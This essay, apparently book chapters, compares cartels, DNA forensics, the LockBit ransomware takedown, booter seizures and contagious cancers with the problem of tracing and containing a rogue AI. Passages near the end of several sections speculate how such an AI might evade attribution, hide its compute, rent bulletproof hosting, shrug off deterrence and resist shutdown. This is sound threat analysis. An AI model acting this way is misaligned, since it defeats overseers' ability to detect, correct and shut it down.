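Mexico's cartels seem to be an exception to the rule that distrust keeps criminal organizations small. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate that the cartels have 175,000 members across 150 groups. Many of these groups have only about 200 members, but the ten largest have more than half the total, and the biggest, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, has about 31,000. Even if these estimates are much too high, the largest cartels are far bigger than the New York bookmakers.

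The estimate comes from a model in which the size of each cartel, Cᵢ, changes through four flows:

dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θ Σⱼ CᵢCⱼSᵢⱼ − ωCᵢ²

The first term is recruitment, which is proportional to the cartel's size. The second is the cartel's share of a fixed number of arrests, where C is the total membership of all cartels. The third is deaths in fights with other cartels, where Sᵢⱼ measures how intensely cartels *i* and *j* fight. The last, which the paper calls saturation, is members dropping out as the group becomes too big to hold together. Because saturation grows with the square of the group's size, a member of a 31,000-person cartel is 155 times as likely to leave this way as a member of a 200-person gang.

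The modelers assumed saturation from the start, so although it resembles the limit that distrust would impose, it is not evidence for that limit. Rojas adds that ω must be extremely small, or the largest cartels would shrink.

The paper concludes that the cartels must recruit 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse. This is hard to reconcile with its figures for 2021, when they recruited about 370 a week and still grew. The 370 may better describe how many they recruited than how many they needed. Turnover is high either way. The paper estimates that of the 285,000 people who belonged to a cartel at some point between 2012 and 2022, 18% were dead and 20% were in prison by the end of that period.

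The policy results also need careful reading. *Science* published the paper alongside a commentary, *Modeling cartel size to inform violence reduction in Mexico*, which summarizes it as concluding that more incarceration will increase cartel employment and violence. That is true only in comparison with 2022. The paper's forecasts for 2027 are:

| Policy | Cartel members | Weekly deaths |
|---|---|---|
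| No change | +26% | +40% |
| Twice as many arrests | +6% | +8% |
| Half as much recruitment | −11% | −25% |

The model predicts that doubling arrests would prevent most of the growth. Cutting recruitment works better, partly because people who are never recruited don't help recruit others. But even with no recruitment, violence would take three years to fall to its 2012 level. Rojas objects to the title's claim that reducing recruitment is "the only way", since a government could both increase arrests and reduce recruitment.

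He also doubts that anyone can work out the number of cartel members from the number lost. A population of 100,000 that recruits 1% gains 1,000 people, as does one of 50,000 that recruits 2%, and the observed deaths and arrests fit either. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues tested other assumptions about how many of the dead and imprisoned were cartel members and got totals between 160,000 and 185,000. Those tests don't resolve the objection, because they kept the same basic model and changed the assumed numbers by only about a fifth.

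The uncertainty about the number of members also affects the argument about trust. If there are 175,000 members, about 12,000 losses a year would mean a 7% annual risk for each. With half as many members, the risk would be 14%, which would give each of them more reason to consider a deal.

Even if the estimate is right, most of those 175,000 people probably do not need to be trusted with much. The model counts everyone who works for a cartel, including people who could identify only a few others. Some are recruited by force rather than for money, as Prieto-Curiel discusses in an interview with AS/COA. Distrust limits how many people can safely know something important, but a cartel can take on many others who do not.

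Trust also matters less when informing rarely leads to a conviction. Rojas notes that Mexico ranks 115th in an international index of the rule of law. A member who expects the police to sell his name to his boss has little reason to talk, whatever the law offers him. A cartel in those conditions can grow well beyond the size at which working courts would have endangered Cosa Nostra.

The cartel model leaves out the effect of members who testify against others, because it assumes that each arrest removes exactly one member. In Palermo, 28 cooperating witnesses helped convict more than 300 people. Extra arrests in Mexico could achieve more than forecast, provided that prosecutors can protect witnesses and check their testimony.

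## How DNA databases identify offenders, and what a digital actor leaves behind

An offender who works alone has no accomplices to inform on him. Joseph James DeAngelo, a former police officer, raped and murdered people across California between 1976 and 1986, and the press later called the unknown attacker the Golden State Killer. Detectives arrested him at 72 because of DNA he had left at a murder in 1980 (Los Angeles Times, 2018). In those 38 years he could change his job, address and habits, but his DNA stayed the same. He pleaded guilty to 13 murders in 2020.

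### From a sample to a name

A forensic laboratory extracts DNA from blood, semen, saliva or skin cells and copies it until there is enough to measure. To make a profile for a police database, it counts how many times a short piece of DNA repeats at each of several places, called markers, where the number varies from person to person. *Bridging Disciplines to Form a New One*, an article on forensic genealogy, says that countries use between 16 and 27 markers, and the United States uses 20. If one unrelated person in ten had the same result at any given marker, and the markers were independent, the chance that an unrelated person would match on all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰.

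Software compares the profile with those of known offenders and with those from other crime scenes. DNA had shown years earlier that one man committed murders in several California towns, but investigators could not identify him. The brother of one victim spent nearly $2 million supporting a 2004 ballot measure that extended the state's database to all felons. But neither that database nor the FBI's contained the profile of the killer, DeAngelo.

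Investigators therefore looked for his relatives. They uploaded a different kind of profile to GEDmatch, a free genealogy site with about 950,000 users' profiles. Such a profile covers 600,000 to a million single-letter differences in DNA, enough to find long stretches that two people inherited from the same ancestor. Becerra-Loaiza, González-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Distant Kinship Inference and Forensic Genetic Genealogy*, give the share of DNA that two relatives can expect to have in common:

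r = Σ (1/2)ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of parent-to-child steps that connect the two people through one ancestor, and the sum covers every such path. Third cousins are connected by eight steps through each of two shared ancestors, so r = 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%. For fifth cousins, r is about 0.05%.

The search found third, fourth and fifth cousins. Investigators traced their common ancestors back to the early 1800s, then spent months working down the family tree until they found a branch that had moved west. DeAngelo's age, movements and police career fitted the case. They followed him and secretly collected his DNA, partly from an item he had thrown away, according to Science News. An ordinary police DNA profile from that sample matched DNA from the crime scenes. A later newspaper investigation, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, found that the team had also covertly searched the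 data of two private companies, despite their privacy policies.

### What can go wrong

DNA can reach a place its owner never visited. *Framed for Murder By His Own DNA* (The Marshall Project, 2018) describes how a California laboratory found the DNA of Lukis Anderson, a homeless man, on the fingernails of a murdered investor. Police charged Anderson with murder, and he spent more than a month in jail before his lawyer learned that he had been in hospital that night, drunk and almost unconscious. Paramedics who treated both men had probably carried his DNA to the scene. In Germany, a woman's DNA got onto cotton swabs at the factory where she worked, and police who used the swabs spent more than 16,000 hours hunting her after her DNA turned up at 40 crime scenes.

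Mixed samples cause errors at the next step. According to a 2024 review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), laboratories agree on good samples from one person but can reach very different results from the same mixture. *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis* tested how often the analysis wrongly includes an innocent person. With three contributors, two of them known, the rate was at least 1 in 100,000 for 36 of 83 groups. That rate is low when police test a single suspect, but if they compared such a mixture with 12 million people from those groups, they would wrongly include about 120.

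A database search can miss the offender because police never took his DNA, or because his sample is still waiting for analysis. A family search can point to the wrong relative because different kinds of cousins can share the same amount of DNA, and some distant cousins share none that a test can detect. In 2014, a search for relatives led Idaho police to suspect Michael Usry of a 1996 murder. His own DNA cleared him, and five years later genealogists led police to the killer. Becerra-Loaiza and colleagues therefore treat a genealogical match as a lead that needs independent confirmation.

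Offenders can't change their DNA, but they can try to leave less of it. The Marshall Project cites a Canadian study of 350 sexual homicides in which about a third of the killers seemed to have tried to do this. Police solved 50% of those cases and 83% of the others.

### Whether databases reduce crime

*The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (Doleac, 2016) compares men released from prison in seven US states in the year before their state expanded its DNA database with men released in the year after. The two groups were similar, except that the second was much more likely to have to give DNA. Comparing offenders inside and outside a database would be misleading, because those inside have usually committed worse crimes.

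For serious violent offenders, the requirement reduced the chance of a new conviction within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17%. For serious property offenders the fall was 6%, and the evidence was weaker. These figures understate the deterrent effect, because a database also helps police convict people who do reoffend. Doleac also estimated that the growth of the average state database from 2000 to 2010 reduced violent crime by between 7% and 45%, a range so wide that the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

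Denmark provides a sharper test. In May 2005 it extended its DNA database from suspects in the most serious crimes to almost anyone charged with an offense that carried 18 months or more in prison. Within months, the share of charged men whom police added to the database rose from 4% to almost 40%. *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) covers 38,674 men aged 18 to 30 who were charged in the two years before or after the change. Registration cut their chance of being convicted again within a year by 42%, from about 15% to about 9%. After three years the gap was smaller and less certain.

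The Danish data also let researchers separate deterrence from detection. The laboratory needed up to four weeks to process a sample, so a database match is unlikely to have led police to anyone they charged within three weeks of a crime. A fall in these fast charges therefore reflects only deterrence, while a change in slower charges can reflect both deterrence and detection. By this method, registration raised the chance that police would solve a registered man's crime from about 40% to about 45%, and reduced the number of crimes by about a third over three years. That is a reduction in crime of about 2.7% for each 1% increase in the chance of detection.

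That ratio is fragile because it divides by a small change in detection and assumes that police would otherwise solve the same share of every offender's crimes. Young men may also have overestimated what the database could do. Still, most of the benefit seems to have come from deterring men from reoffending rather than from catching them.

### Why certainty matters more than severity

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people commit a crime when they expect to gain more than it will cost them. In the simplest version,

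expected cost = p × s

where *p* is the probability of punishment and *s* is its severity. A 10% chance of five years in prison has an expected cost of half a year. Doubling either number doubles the cost, so on this formula certainty and severity matter equally.

If offenders care less about the distant future than the near future, doubling the sentence deters them less than doubling their chance of being caught. Suppose a man gives each further year in prison 20% less weight than the year before. Five years then count as 3.4 years to him, and ten years as 4.5. Doubling the sentence from five years to ten makes the threat only a third stronger, while doubling the chance of being caught makes it twice as strong. Catching offenders sooner also stops those who would have kept offending.

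*Criminal Deterrence*, a 2017 review of the economic research by Chalfin and McCrary, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less that it responds to harsher sentences. In *Reforming Criminal Justice*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin argues that the certainty of being caught is what deters crime, and the US National Institute of Justice adopted his conclusion in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). But raising that certainty can be expensive. Doleac estimates that preventing one serious offense costs about $7,600 through longer sentences, at least $26,300 through hiring police, and less than $600 through DNA profiling.

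### Evidence from digital acts

Because a program leaves no DNA, investigators trying to attribute a cyberattack have to rely on what the attackers rented, wrote, paid for and got wrong. Attackers can change or forge most of this evidence.

Investigators often start with the internet addresses an attack came from and try to find out who rented the servers and registered the domain names. If two attacks use the same server, the same group may be behind both. But attackers can rent servers under stolen names or work through hijacked computers. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian hacking group, had taken over the tools and servers of an Iranian group, so some of its attacks appeared to come from Iran.

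Programmers also reuse code. Researchers linked WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in 2017, to North Korea partly because it shared code with earlier North Korean tools. The next year, hackers who disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics faked such a link by copying into their program a hidden record of how North Korean malware had been built. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the record did not match the rest of the code, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military officers over the attack.

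Working hours can suggest where people live. In 2014 the security company FireEye reported that one group had built 89% of its malware during Moscow office hours. A programmer can fake this evidence by resetting a computer's clock, and an AI system can work at any hour.

Bitcoin payments are harder to disguise, because every transfer stays on a permanent public record. Hackers stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, and US agents traced the money to a couple in New York and arrested them in 2022. Thieves can still mix their coins with other people's, switch to a more private currency or pay with somebody else's account.

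A mistake often connects an online identity to a person. Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, once advertised for technical help using an email address that contained his full name. A tax investigator found the post with an ordinary web search. An AI system might make mistakes too, but it would have no childhood friends, old email address or home town for them to reveal.

Forging one clue is fairly easy, but keeping all the clues consistent over many attacks is much harder. Analysts can therefore often tell that one group carried out a series of attacks, much as DNA linked the California murders before anyone could name the killer.

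An AI system's weights may be its closest equivalent to DNA. Investigators who recover the weights from a seized machine can compare them with those of known models. But further training changes the weights, and a match would not show which copy was the rogue one, because thousands of people may be running the same open-weight model legitimately.

### How often police catch anyone

US police cleared about 58% of murders in 2023, according to the FBI, mostly by arresting someone. In the Danish study, the clearance rate was about 80% for violent crime and 30% for property crime. Those rates exclude offenses that police almost never solve, such as bicycle theft.

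The best-known figure for cybercrime is far lower. Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2018 that about 0.3% of reported incidents in the United States led to an arrest, or perhaps 0.05% of all incidents, including unreported ones.

This estimate is weak as well as old. It compares total arrests with total complaints instead of following individual cases. One arrested hacker may be responsible for thousands of complaints, and foreign police may make arrests that US statistics miss. The police learn of nearly every murder, but nobody knows how many victims of online crime never report it. The comparison also sets murder against many small frauds that no detective investigates. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, it would still be only 3%.

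Poor attribution is only part of the reason, since police have identified leaders of ransomware gangs who live in countries that will not hand them over.

### Attribution without a body to arrest

Once DeAngelo was in prison, he could not attack anyone else, because there was only one of him. If investigators trace an attack to one copy of a rogue AI, the owner of the machine can switch that copy off, but a thousand others may still be running. Attribution would still be useful. Knowing which model was responsible would help its developer look for the fault and work out which other copies might have it. Investigators who learned how the system got loose could also find a person or company that released it, hosted it or ignored warnings. They have money or freedom to lose, so the deterrence formula still applies to them.

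Deterrence may not apply to the AI system itself. If the system does not mind being punished, *s* is zero, and the threat of punishment will not deter it, however likely detection is. The Danish results suggest this could matter, because deterrence had a larger effect than detection there. A system that pursues a goal might want to avoid being shut down, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. But losing one copy in a thousand would barely hinder it, and it might respond by hiding better, as the careful killers in the Canadian study did. Nobody has evidence on how a rogue AI would weigh such a threat.

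Attribution would also have to be quick. The 1980 sample was still usable in 2018, but many companies delete their server logs after a few weeks or months.

### Logs, electricity and money

A rogue AI would leave traces of a different kind, because it has to run somewhere. A server with eight high-end AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts at full load, as much as eight average American homes. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting it costs about $140,000 a year. The company that owns the server keeps records of payments, usage and network traffic, which customers normally can't edit. When criminals hijack cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, the victims often find out from the bill.

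Such records can show where a program is running even if nobody knows what it has done. That may be enough to contain it, because an owner can shut down a machine without proving which copy carried out which attack.

But somebody has to check the records. One more busy server does not stand out in a large data center, and an AI system could pay its rent on time with stolen or earned money. A small model can run on a gaming computer in somebody's home, where it might add only a few dollars a week to the electricity bill.

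## LockBit and policing crime that runs as software

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files, so that the victim needs the attacker's key to read them. Criminals can copy it for free and use it against computers in other countries, so it shows how well policing works when the attacker's main tool is software. LockBit, once the world's largest ransomware group, is the best-documented case because British police took over its servers in February 2024 and published much of what they found.

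### Ransomware as a service

LockBit rented its software to other criminals, an arrangement called ransomware as a service. The developer wrote the program and ran the servers, and customers, known as affiliates, carried out the attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) describes the business in its indictment of Dmitry Khoroshev. It accuses Khoroshev, a Russian who has not stood trial, of running LockBit from 2019.

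An affiliate first got into a company's network, sometimes with a stolen password bought from another criminal. He used an online control panel to generate a copy of the ransomware for that victim. He then copied the victim's data to a server, encrypted the originals and left a note demanding payment, usually in bitcoin. The panel had a chat feature for negotiating. If the victim refused to pay, LockBit could publish the data on its "leak site". If the victim paid, the affiliate normally kept 80% and Khoroshev took 20%.

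The prosecutors say LockBit attacked about 2,500 victims in nearly 120 countries and collected at least $500 million, of which Khoroshev received at least $100 million.

### What copying changed

LockBit's affiliates could all use the same program at once, and more copies could be made for free, whereas a gang that robs banks needs people at every bank. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, or roughly 350 a month. They did not launch all of them, but at least 2,110 victims entered some kind of negotiation.

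Unlike a heroin wholesaler, Khoroshev could also advertise for recruits. He did so on criminal forums under a false name, and affiliates who had never met him could not identify him by sight. He looked for affiliates whose previous groups the police had broken up, and he paid people $1,000 to have the LockBit logo tattooed on them.

Khoroshev still distrusted his affiliates. He demanded identity documents from some of them, monitored their negotiations and kept a database of who had attacked whom. A Mafia boss could keep this information in his head, but Khoroshev stored it on a server, where one break-in would expose everybody.

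Skill was harder to copy than software. Of the 194 affiliates British police identified, 75 never negotiated with a victim and another 39 negotiated but apparently never received a ransom, so up to 59% earned nothing after paying thousands to join. Breaking into networks has since become cheaper, partly because of automation. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) cites an estimate that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026.

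LockBit also lost control of its software in September 2022, when someone, reportedly an unhappy developer, leaked the builder, the program that generates the ransomware. Anyone who had it could make working copies without paying Khoroshev his 20%, and a gang called Bl00dy was doing so within days. The security company Kaspersky later examined nearly 400 LockBit samples and traced about 300 to the leaked builder. People who used it had to handle their own negotiations and leak sites, but no police operation against Khoroshev could take the builder away from them.

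### Operation Cronos

Holyrood's *UK leads international crackdown of major cybercriminal group* reports that the European case against LockBit began in April 2022 at the request of the French authorities. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) led the investigation, Operation Cronos, with the FBI and partners from nine other countries. The investigators secretly got into LockBit's network, and on February 19, 2024, its sites went offline. By that evening the sites were back, with a notice that the police controlled them.

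The National Crime Agency (NCA) took LockBit's control panel, leak site, source code and records on affiliates. Its partners took down 34 servers in eight countries, none of them Russia, and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Police arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine. The NCA's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* adds that investigators obtained over 1,000 decryption keys, which could unlock victims' files. By May they had more than 2,500 keys.

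The police also tried to destroy LockBit's reputation. The NCA redesigned the group's leak site instead of closing it at once, and used it to post new revelations about the group every day for a week, including a list of affiliates. It revealed that LockBit had kept data belonging to victims who had paid to have it deleted. This gave future victims a reason not to pay, and the list gave affiliates a reason to worry about what else Khoroshev had stored.

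In May the NCA and its partners named Khoroshev, who had offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. The United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, and joined Britain and Australia in imposing sanctions on him. LockBit had apologized for an attack on a children's hospital and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible, but the NCA revealed that he had stayed and built 127 attacks. US prosecutors said that after the takedown, Khoroshev had offered to help the police in exchange for his competitors' names.

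This publicity exploited a weakness that ransomware shares with the Mafia's protection business. Victims pay only if they expect the criminals to keep their word, and affiliates work only if they expect their share. In March 2024, BlackCat, another large ransomware group, shut down after apparently keeping a $22 million ransom that it should have split with an affiliate.

### LockBit after the takedown

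LockBit was back within about a week with restored servers and a new leak site. The NCA found that the group had padded the site with old victims and attacks by others. By May, the average number of LockBit attacks per month in Britain had fallen by 73%, and the count of affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. The drop in affiliates is probably exaggerated, because the earlier count included everyone who had used the service, while the later one included only active affiliates. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024.

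In May 2025 an unknown hacker broke into LockBit's new control panel and published its database, including thousands of negotiation messages. LockBit released version 5.0 of its software that September and was claiming new victims by the end of the year, but it did not regain its old position. The National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos* puts LockBit's share of attacks in the year before the takedown at 25%. In 2025 a rival service, Qilin, claimed the most victims, and by one count as many as 85 groups were active. The market remained fragmented in early 2026.

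Cronos badly damaged the group, but many of the people behind it took their skills elsewhere. A year later, a researcher at the security company Secureworks told Computer Weekly that affiliates had scattered to other schemes or started working independently.

### How long takedowns last

LockBit is only one case, and a fall in its attacks could mean that affiliates had switched to another program. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened to the whole criminal market for booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and many customers are teenagers who want to disrupt online games or school exams.

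On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. In May 2023 the FBI seized 13 more addresses, most belonging to booters that had come back. Vu and colleagues recorded visits to the seized sites and compared the number of attacks in four datasets with the number expected from earlier trends and seasonal patterns.

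| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from buying a new address to being online | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on attacks | 20–40% fewer, for about six weeks at most | None detectable |

Nearly half of the booters hit by the first seizures never came back, and the new addresses of the others attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. But the two largest booters, which accounted for over half of all the attacks that booters reported, survived, and small new services appeared. Within six weeks, customers were launching as many attacks as before.

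The size of the fall is less certain than its duration. Raw weekly counts dropped by about 18% in one dataset and by half in another. Attacks also often decline around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat the measured effect as an upper limit.

In terms of the growth model, the first wave removed many attackers at once but did not keep removing them. Police would have had to repeat it about every six weeks to hold attacks down. The second wave suggests that repeating it might not have worked, because the less committed operators had already left and the rest had learned to rebuild faster.

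The effects of discouraging customers may last longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that using one was illegal. During those six months, the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

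### Losses and ransom payments

Cybercrime as a whole is growing. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Online fraud, such as fake investments, made up 85% of the total. Ransomware accounted for only $32.3 million, but Security Point Break (2026) reports that the FBI considers this figure too low because many victims leave out the cost of repairs and lost business.

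Ransom payments have followed a different course:

| Year | Payments traced by Chainalysis | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $567 million | 79% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 72% |
| 2024 | $892 million | 64% |
| 2025 | $820 million | 29% |

The percentages come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. A separate count of reports from US banks and other financial firms shows the same peak, with payments of $1.1 billion in 2023, up 77% from 2022, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reports ransomware payments exceeded $2.1B from 2022 to 2024* (2025). Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the share of its clients who paid fell to a new low in the second quarter of 2026.

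The decline in total payments is small and may not be real. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it as it identified more payments. It expects the 2025 figure to rise too, to about $900 million. The share of victims who paid is also uncertain because it depends partly on the gangs' claims. Several groups listed old victims again or copied names from other groups' sites, which makes the share look lower than it is.

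Ransom payments can fall while the damage grows, because they measure what attackers earn rather than what victims lose. The number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025, while better backups and fear of legal trouble made companies less willing to pay. Companies that refuse still have to repair their systems. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* reports that the casino company MGM paid nothing after an attack in 2023 but estimated its costs at over $100 million. In 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and cost an estimated $2.5 billion, about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced that year.

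Lower payments could still reduce attacks later by making the business less profitable. So far, attackers have responded partly by demanding more from those who do pay. The median payment rose from about $12,700 in 2024 to nearly $60,000 in 2025.

### Safe havens

A safe haven is a country whose government won't arrest certain criminals or hand them over. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, so Khoroshev is fairly safe from American courts as long as he stays there and Russian prosecutors leave him alone. When the United States charged him, it accused Russia of harboring cybercriminals, according to OCCRP's *US Charges LockBit Ransomware Mastermind, Offers $10M Reward* (2024). LockBit officially banned attacks on Russian victims, which would have given Russian police less reason to act, but affiliates broke the rule several times.

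Russia does not always shelter ransomware criminals. It charged Mikhail Matveev, one of LockBit's affiliates, in late 2024. Sanctions can also affect people the police cannot arrest, by making it illegal for many victims to pay them and harder for them to spend their money abroad.

North Korea's government employs thieves as well as sheltering them. On October 29, 2026, hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They needed only minutes, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the hackers used a self-destruct mechanism to erase their tools and traces, but the FBI still publicly blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor within two days.

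Naming the thieves did not make it possible to arrest them, so the authorities pursued the money. The US Secret Service began working with companies to freeze it within minutes, and they had frozen about $3 billion by November 2. The thieves or their helpers moved the rest through some 12,000 accounts, switching to a new one every 25 seconds. At that speed, a list of suspicious accounts is out of date almost as soon as investigators publish it. Analysts believed an ordinary automated program was moving the money under human supervision.

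One researcher told Greig that TraderTraitor usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers, who bear the risk of losing them. Some trading platforms said they could not block the transfers because nobody controls their systems. Shelter therefore helps thieves most when they also have somewhere to send the money.

North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 59% of all that was stolen, according to *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025). By early November 2026, they accounted for almost 90% of the year's losses from cryptocurrency hacks.

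### Copying or shelter?

Policing may be becoming less effective against these crimes because criminals can copy their tools and rebuild within hours. Or it may fail mainly because some governments protect the criminals, in which case ordinary policing would work if those governments cooperated. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know how well policing works against attackers who have copyable tools but no safe haven.

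The booters come closest to such a test. US companies had registered 43 of the 49 addresses in the first wave and helped the FBI seize them, but half the booters came back and attacks recovered within six weeks. This favors the first explanation, but not decisively. The police had seized the addresses of 48 services and announced only seven arrests, and Vu and colleagues do not show where the operators who returned were living. Some may have been in safe havens, and others within easy reach of police who lacked the time or evidence to arrest them.

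LockBit's members provide better evidence about shelter. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware* listed six charged members. Two were in custody, one in the United States and one in Canada. Police later arrested a developer, Rostislav Panev, in Israel. Western police caught all three outside Russia, while Khoroshev remains free though they know his name and face.

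It is less clear whether arresting more people would reduce attacks by much. In July 2025, within three months of attacks on the retailer Marks & Spencer and other shops, British police arrested four of the suspects, aged 17 to 20. About two months later, hackers who claimed links to the same circle said they had attacked Jaguar Land Rover. One case can't show what would have happened without the arrests.

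The two explanations probably account for different failures. Shelter explains why LockBit's leader is free and why nobody has arrested the Binance thieves. Copying better explains why the number of attacks recovers after a takedown. If Russia handed over Khoroshev, the leaked builder would still work, and affiliates could still rent software from other groups. A stronger test would track similar services over time, comparing those whose operators had all been arrested with those that had lost only their web addresses.

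Unlike many LockBit affiliates, copies of a rogue AI would not lack skill. They would have no citizenship to protect them, but they could benefit from a safe haven for servers. Some "bulletproof" hosting companies already rent computers to criminals and ignore complaints from abroad. Governments sanctioned several of them in 2025, which raised attackers' costs, according to Chainalysis, but did not drastically reduce the number of attacks.

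## Contagious cancers and telling a hostile copy from one's own

A hosting company that wants to shut down rogue AI first has to recognize it. That may be hard, because a stolen copy of a model can be identical to the copies its owner runs. Animals have a similar problem with cancer, which grows from the body's own cells. A cancer normally dies with the animal it started in, but in a few species cancer cells have spread from one animal to another for decades or even thousands of years. The immune system should reject these cells as it would a badly matched transplant.

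### How the immune system recognizes a threat

Innate immunity, the fastest part of the vertebrate immune system, responds to molecules that many microbes have and animals lack, such as a component of the outer membrane of many bacteria. An animal can therefore react within hours to a species of microbe it has never met. Innate immunity doesn't help in this way against cells from another animal of the same species, because they carry no microbial molecules.

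The immune system also checks samples of what cells contain. Nearly every cell breaks down some of the proteins inside it and displays the fragments on its surface, held by molecules called major histocompatibility complex (MHC) class I. White blood cells called T cells inspect the fragments. If a virus has infected the cell, some of the fragments are viral, and a T cell whose receptor fits one of them can kill the cell. MHC molecules differ a lot between individuals, which is one reason T cells attack transplanted organs.

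The body makes T-cell receptors largely at random, so some of them fit its own proteins. T cells mature in the thymus, where those that react too strongly to the body's proteins die (Phatak, 2026, *Peripheral Immune Tolerance and the 2025 Nobel Prize*). Some survive, but a second safeguard, regulatory T cells, stops other immune cells from attacking the body (Karolinska Institutet, 2025). When these safeguards fail, people develop autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes, multiple sclerosis or lupus.

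T cells would have nothing to inspect on a cell that displayed no MHC class I. Natural killer cells, another kind of white blood cell, partly make up for this. Contact with normal MHC class I inhibits them, so they tend to kill cells that lack it.

The immunologist Polly Matzinger doubts that the immune system works by separating self from non-self. She writes in *An Innate Sense of Danger* (2002) that she gave up the idea because too many findings did not fit it. One of her examples, reported in Dermatology Times, is that mothers do not reject their fetuses, which carry the father's proteins. *The danger model* (2002) outlines her alternative, that the immune system responds more to things that do damage than to things that are foreign. Injured cells release molecules that healthy cells keep inside, and these set off a response.

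Critics object that "danger" is hard to define, and that if it means whatever provokes an immune response, the theory explains nothing. Both accounts may be partly right. A T cell generally needs two signals before its first attack: a fragment that fits its receptor and a separate sign of trouble.

### The facial tumors of Tasmanian devils

Tasmanian devils are meat-eating marsupials about the size of a small dog. They often bite each other's faces when they feed and mate, and since at least 1996 these bites have spread a cancer. The tumors in different devils have nearly identical chromosome rearrangements because they all descend from a cell of one female. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* (Siddle and Kaufman, 2014) reports that almost every infected devil dies, usually three to nine months after the tumor becomes visible. At nine infected sites, the number of devils fell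 by an average of 77%, according to *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025).

Biologists first suspected that inbreeding let the cancer spread. Devils have little variety in their MHC genes, so a devil's T cells might not recognize another devil's cells as foreign. Kreiss, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Allorecognition in the Tasmanian Devil* (2011) by exchanging skin grafts between unrelated devils. Five of the eight grafts healed into place, and within about two weeks the recipients were rejecting all five. One devil rejected skin from a donor whose MHC variants matched its own in every gene region tested. Devils can therefore recognize foreign tissue, and inbreeding alone doesn't explain the spread.

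A better explanation is that the tumor cells have little or no MHC class I on their surface, as Siddle and Kaufman (2013) report in *A tale of two tumours*. The cells have turned down several genes needed to assemble and load these molecules. The change is at least partly reversible, since the molecules returned when researchers treated tumor cells with interferon gamma, a signal that immune cells release. *Class II transactivator induces expression of MHC-I and MHC-II* adds that the cells have also lost one of their two copies of a gene for part of the molecule. Natural killer cells should attack cells with so little MHC class I, but Siddle and Kaufman could not explain why they don't.

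Biologists discovered a second contagious cancer in southern Tasmania in 2014. It began in a male devil, and its cells do display MHC class I. In *The newly-arisen Devil facial tumour disease 2 (DFT2) reveals a mechanism*, Caldwell, Coleby and colleagues (2018) examined which variants the cells produced. The most common variant made up 22 of 61 sequences, and all three infected devils they examined also had it. The tumor's cells may therefore look partly like the host's own.

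The older devil cancer displays almost none of the MHC molecules that identify a cell to the immune system, while the newer one displays MHC molecules that many devils share. The newer cancer may be losing its MHC molecules too, since one of the six tumors that Caldwell and colleagues stained had none of the most variable kinds.

### The venereal tumor of dogs

Dogs have a much older contagious cancer, which spreads during mating. *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage* (Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues, 2019) compared DNA from 546 tumors in 43 countries and concluded that the cancer arose in a single dog, probably in Asia, between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago. It spread around the world within the last 500 years, probably with dogs on ships.

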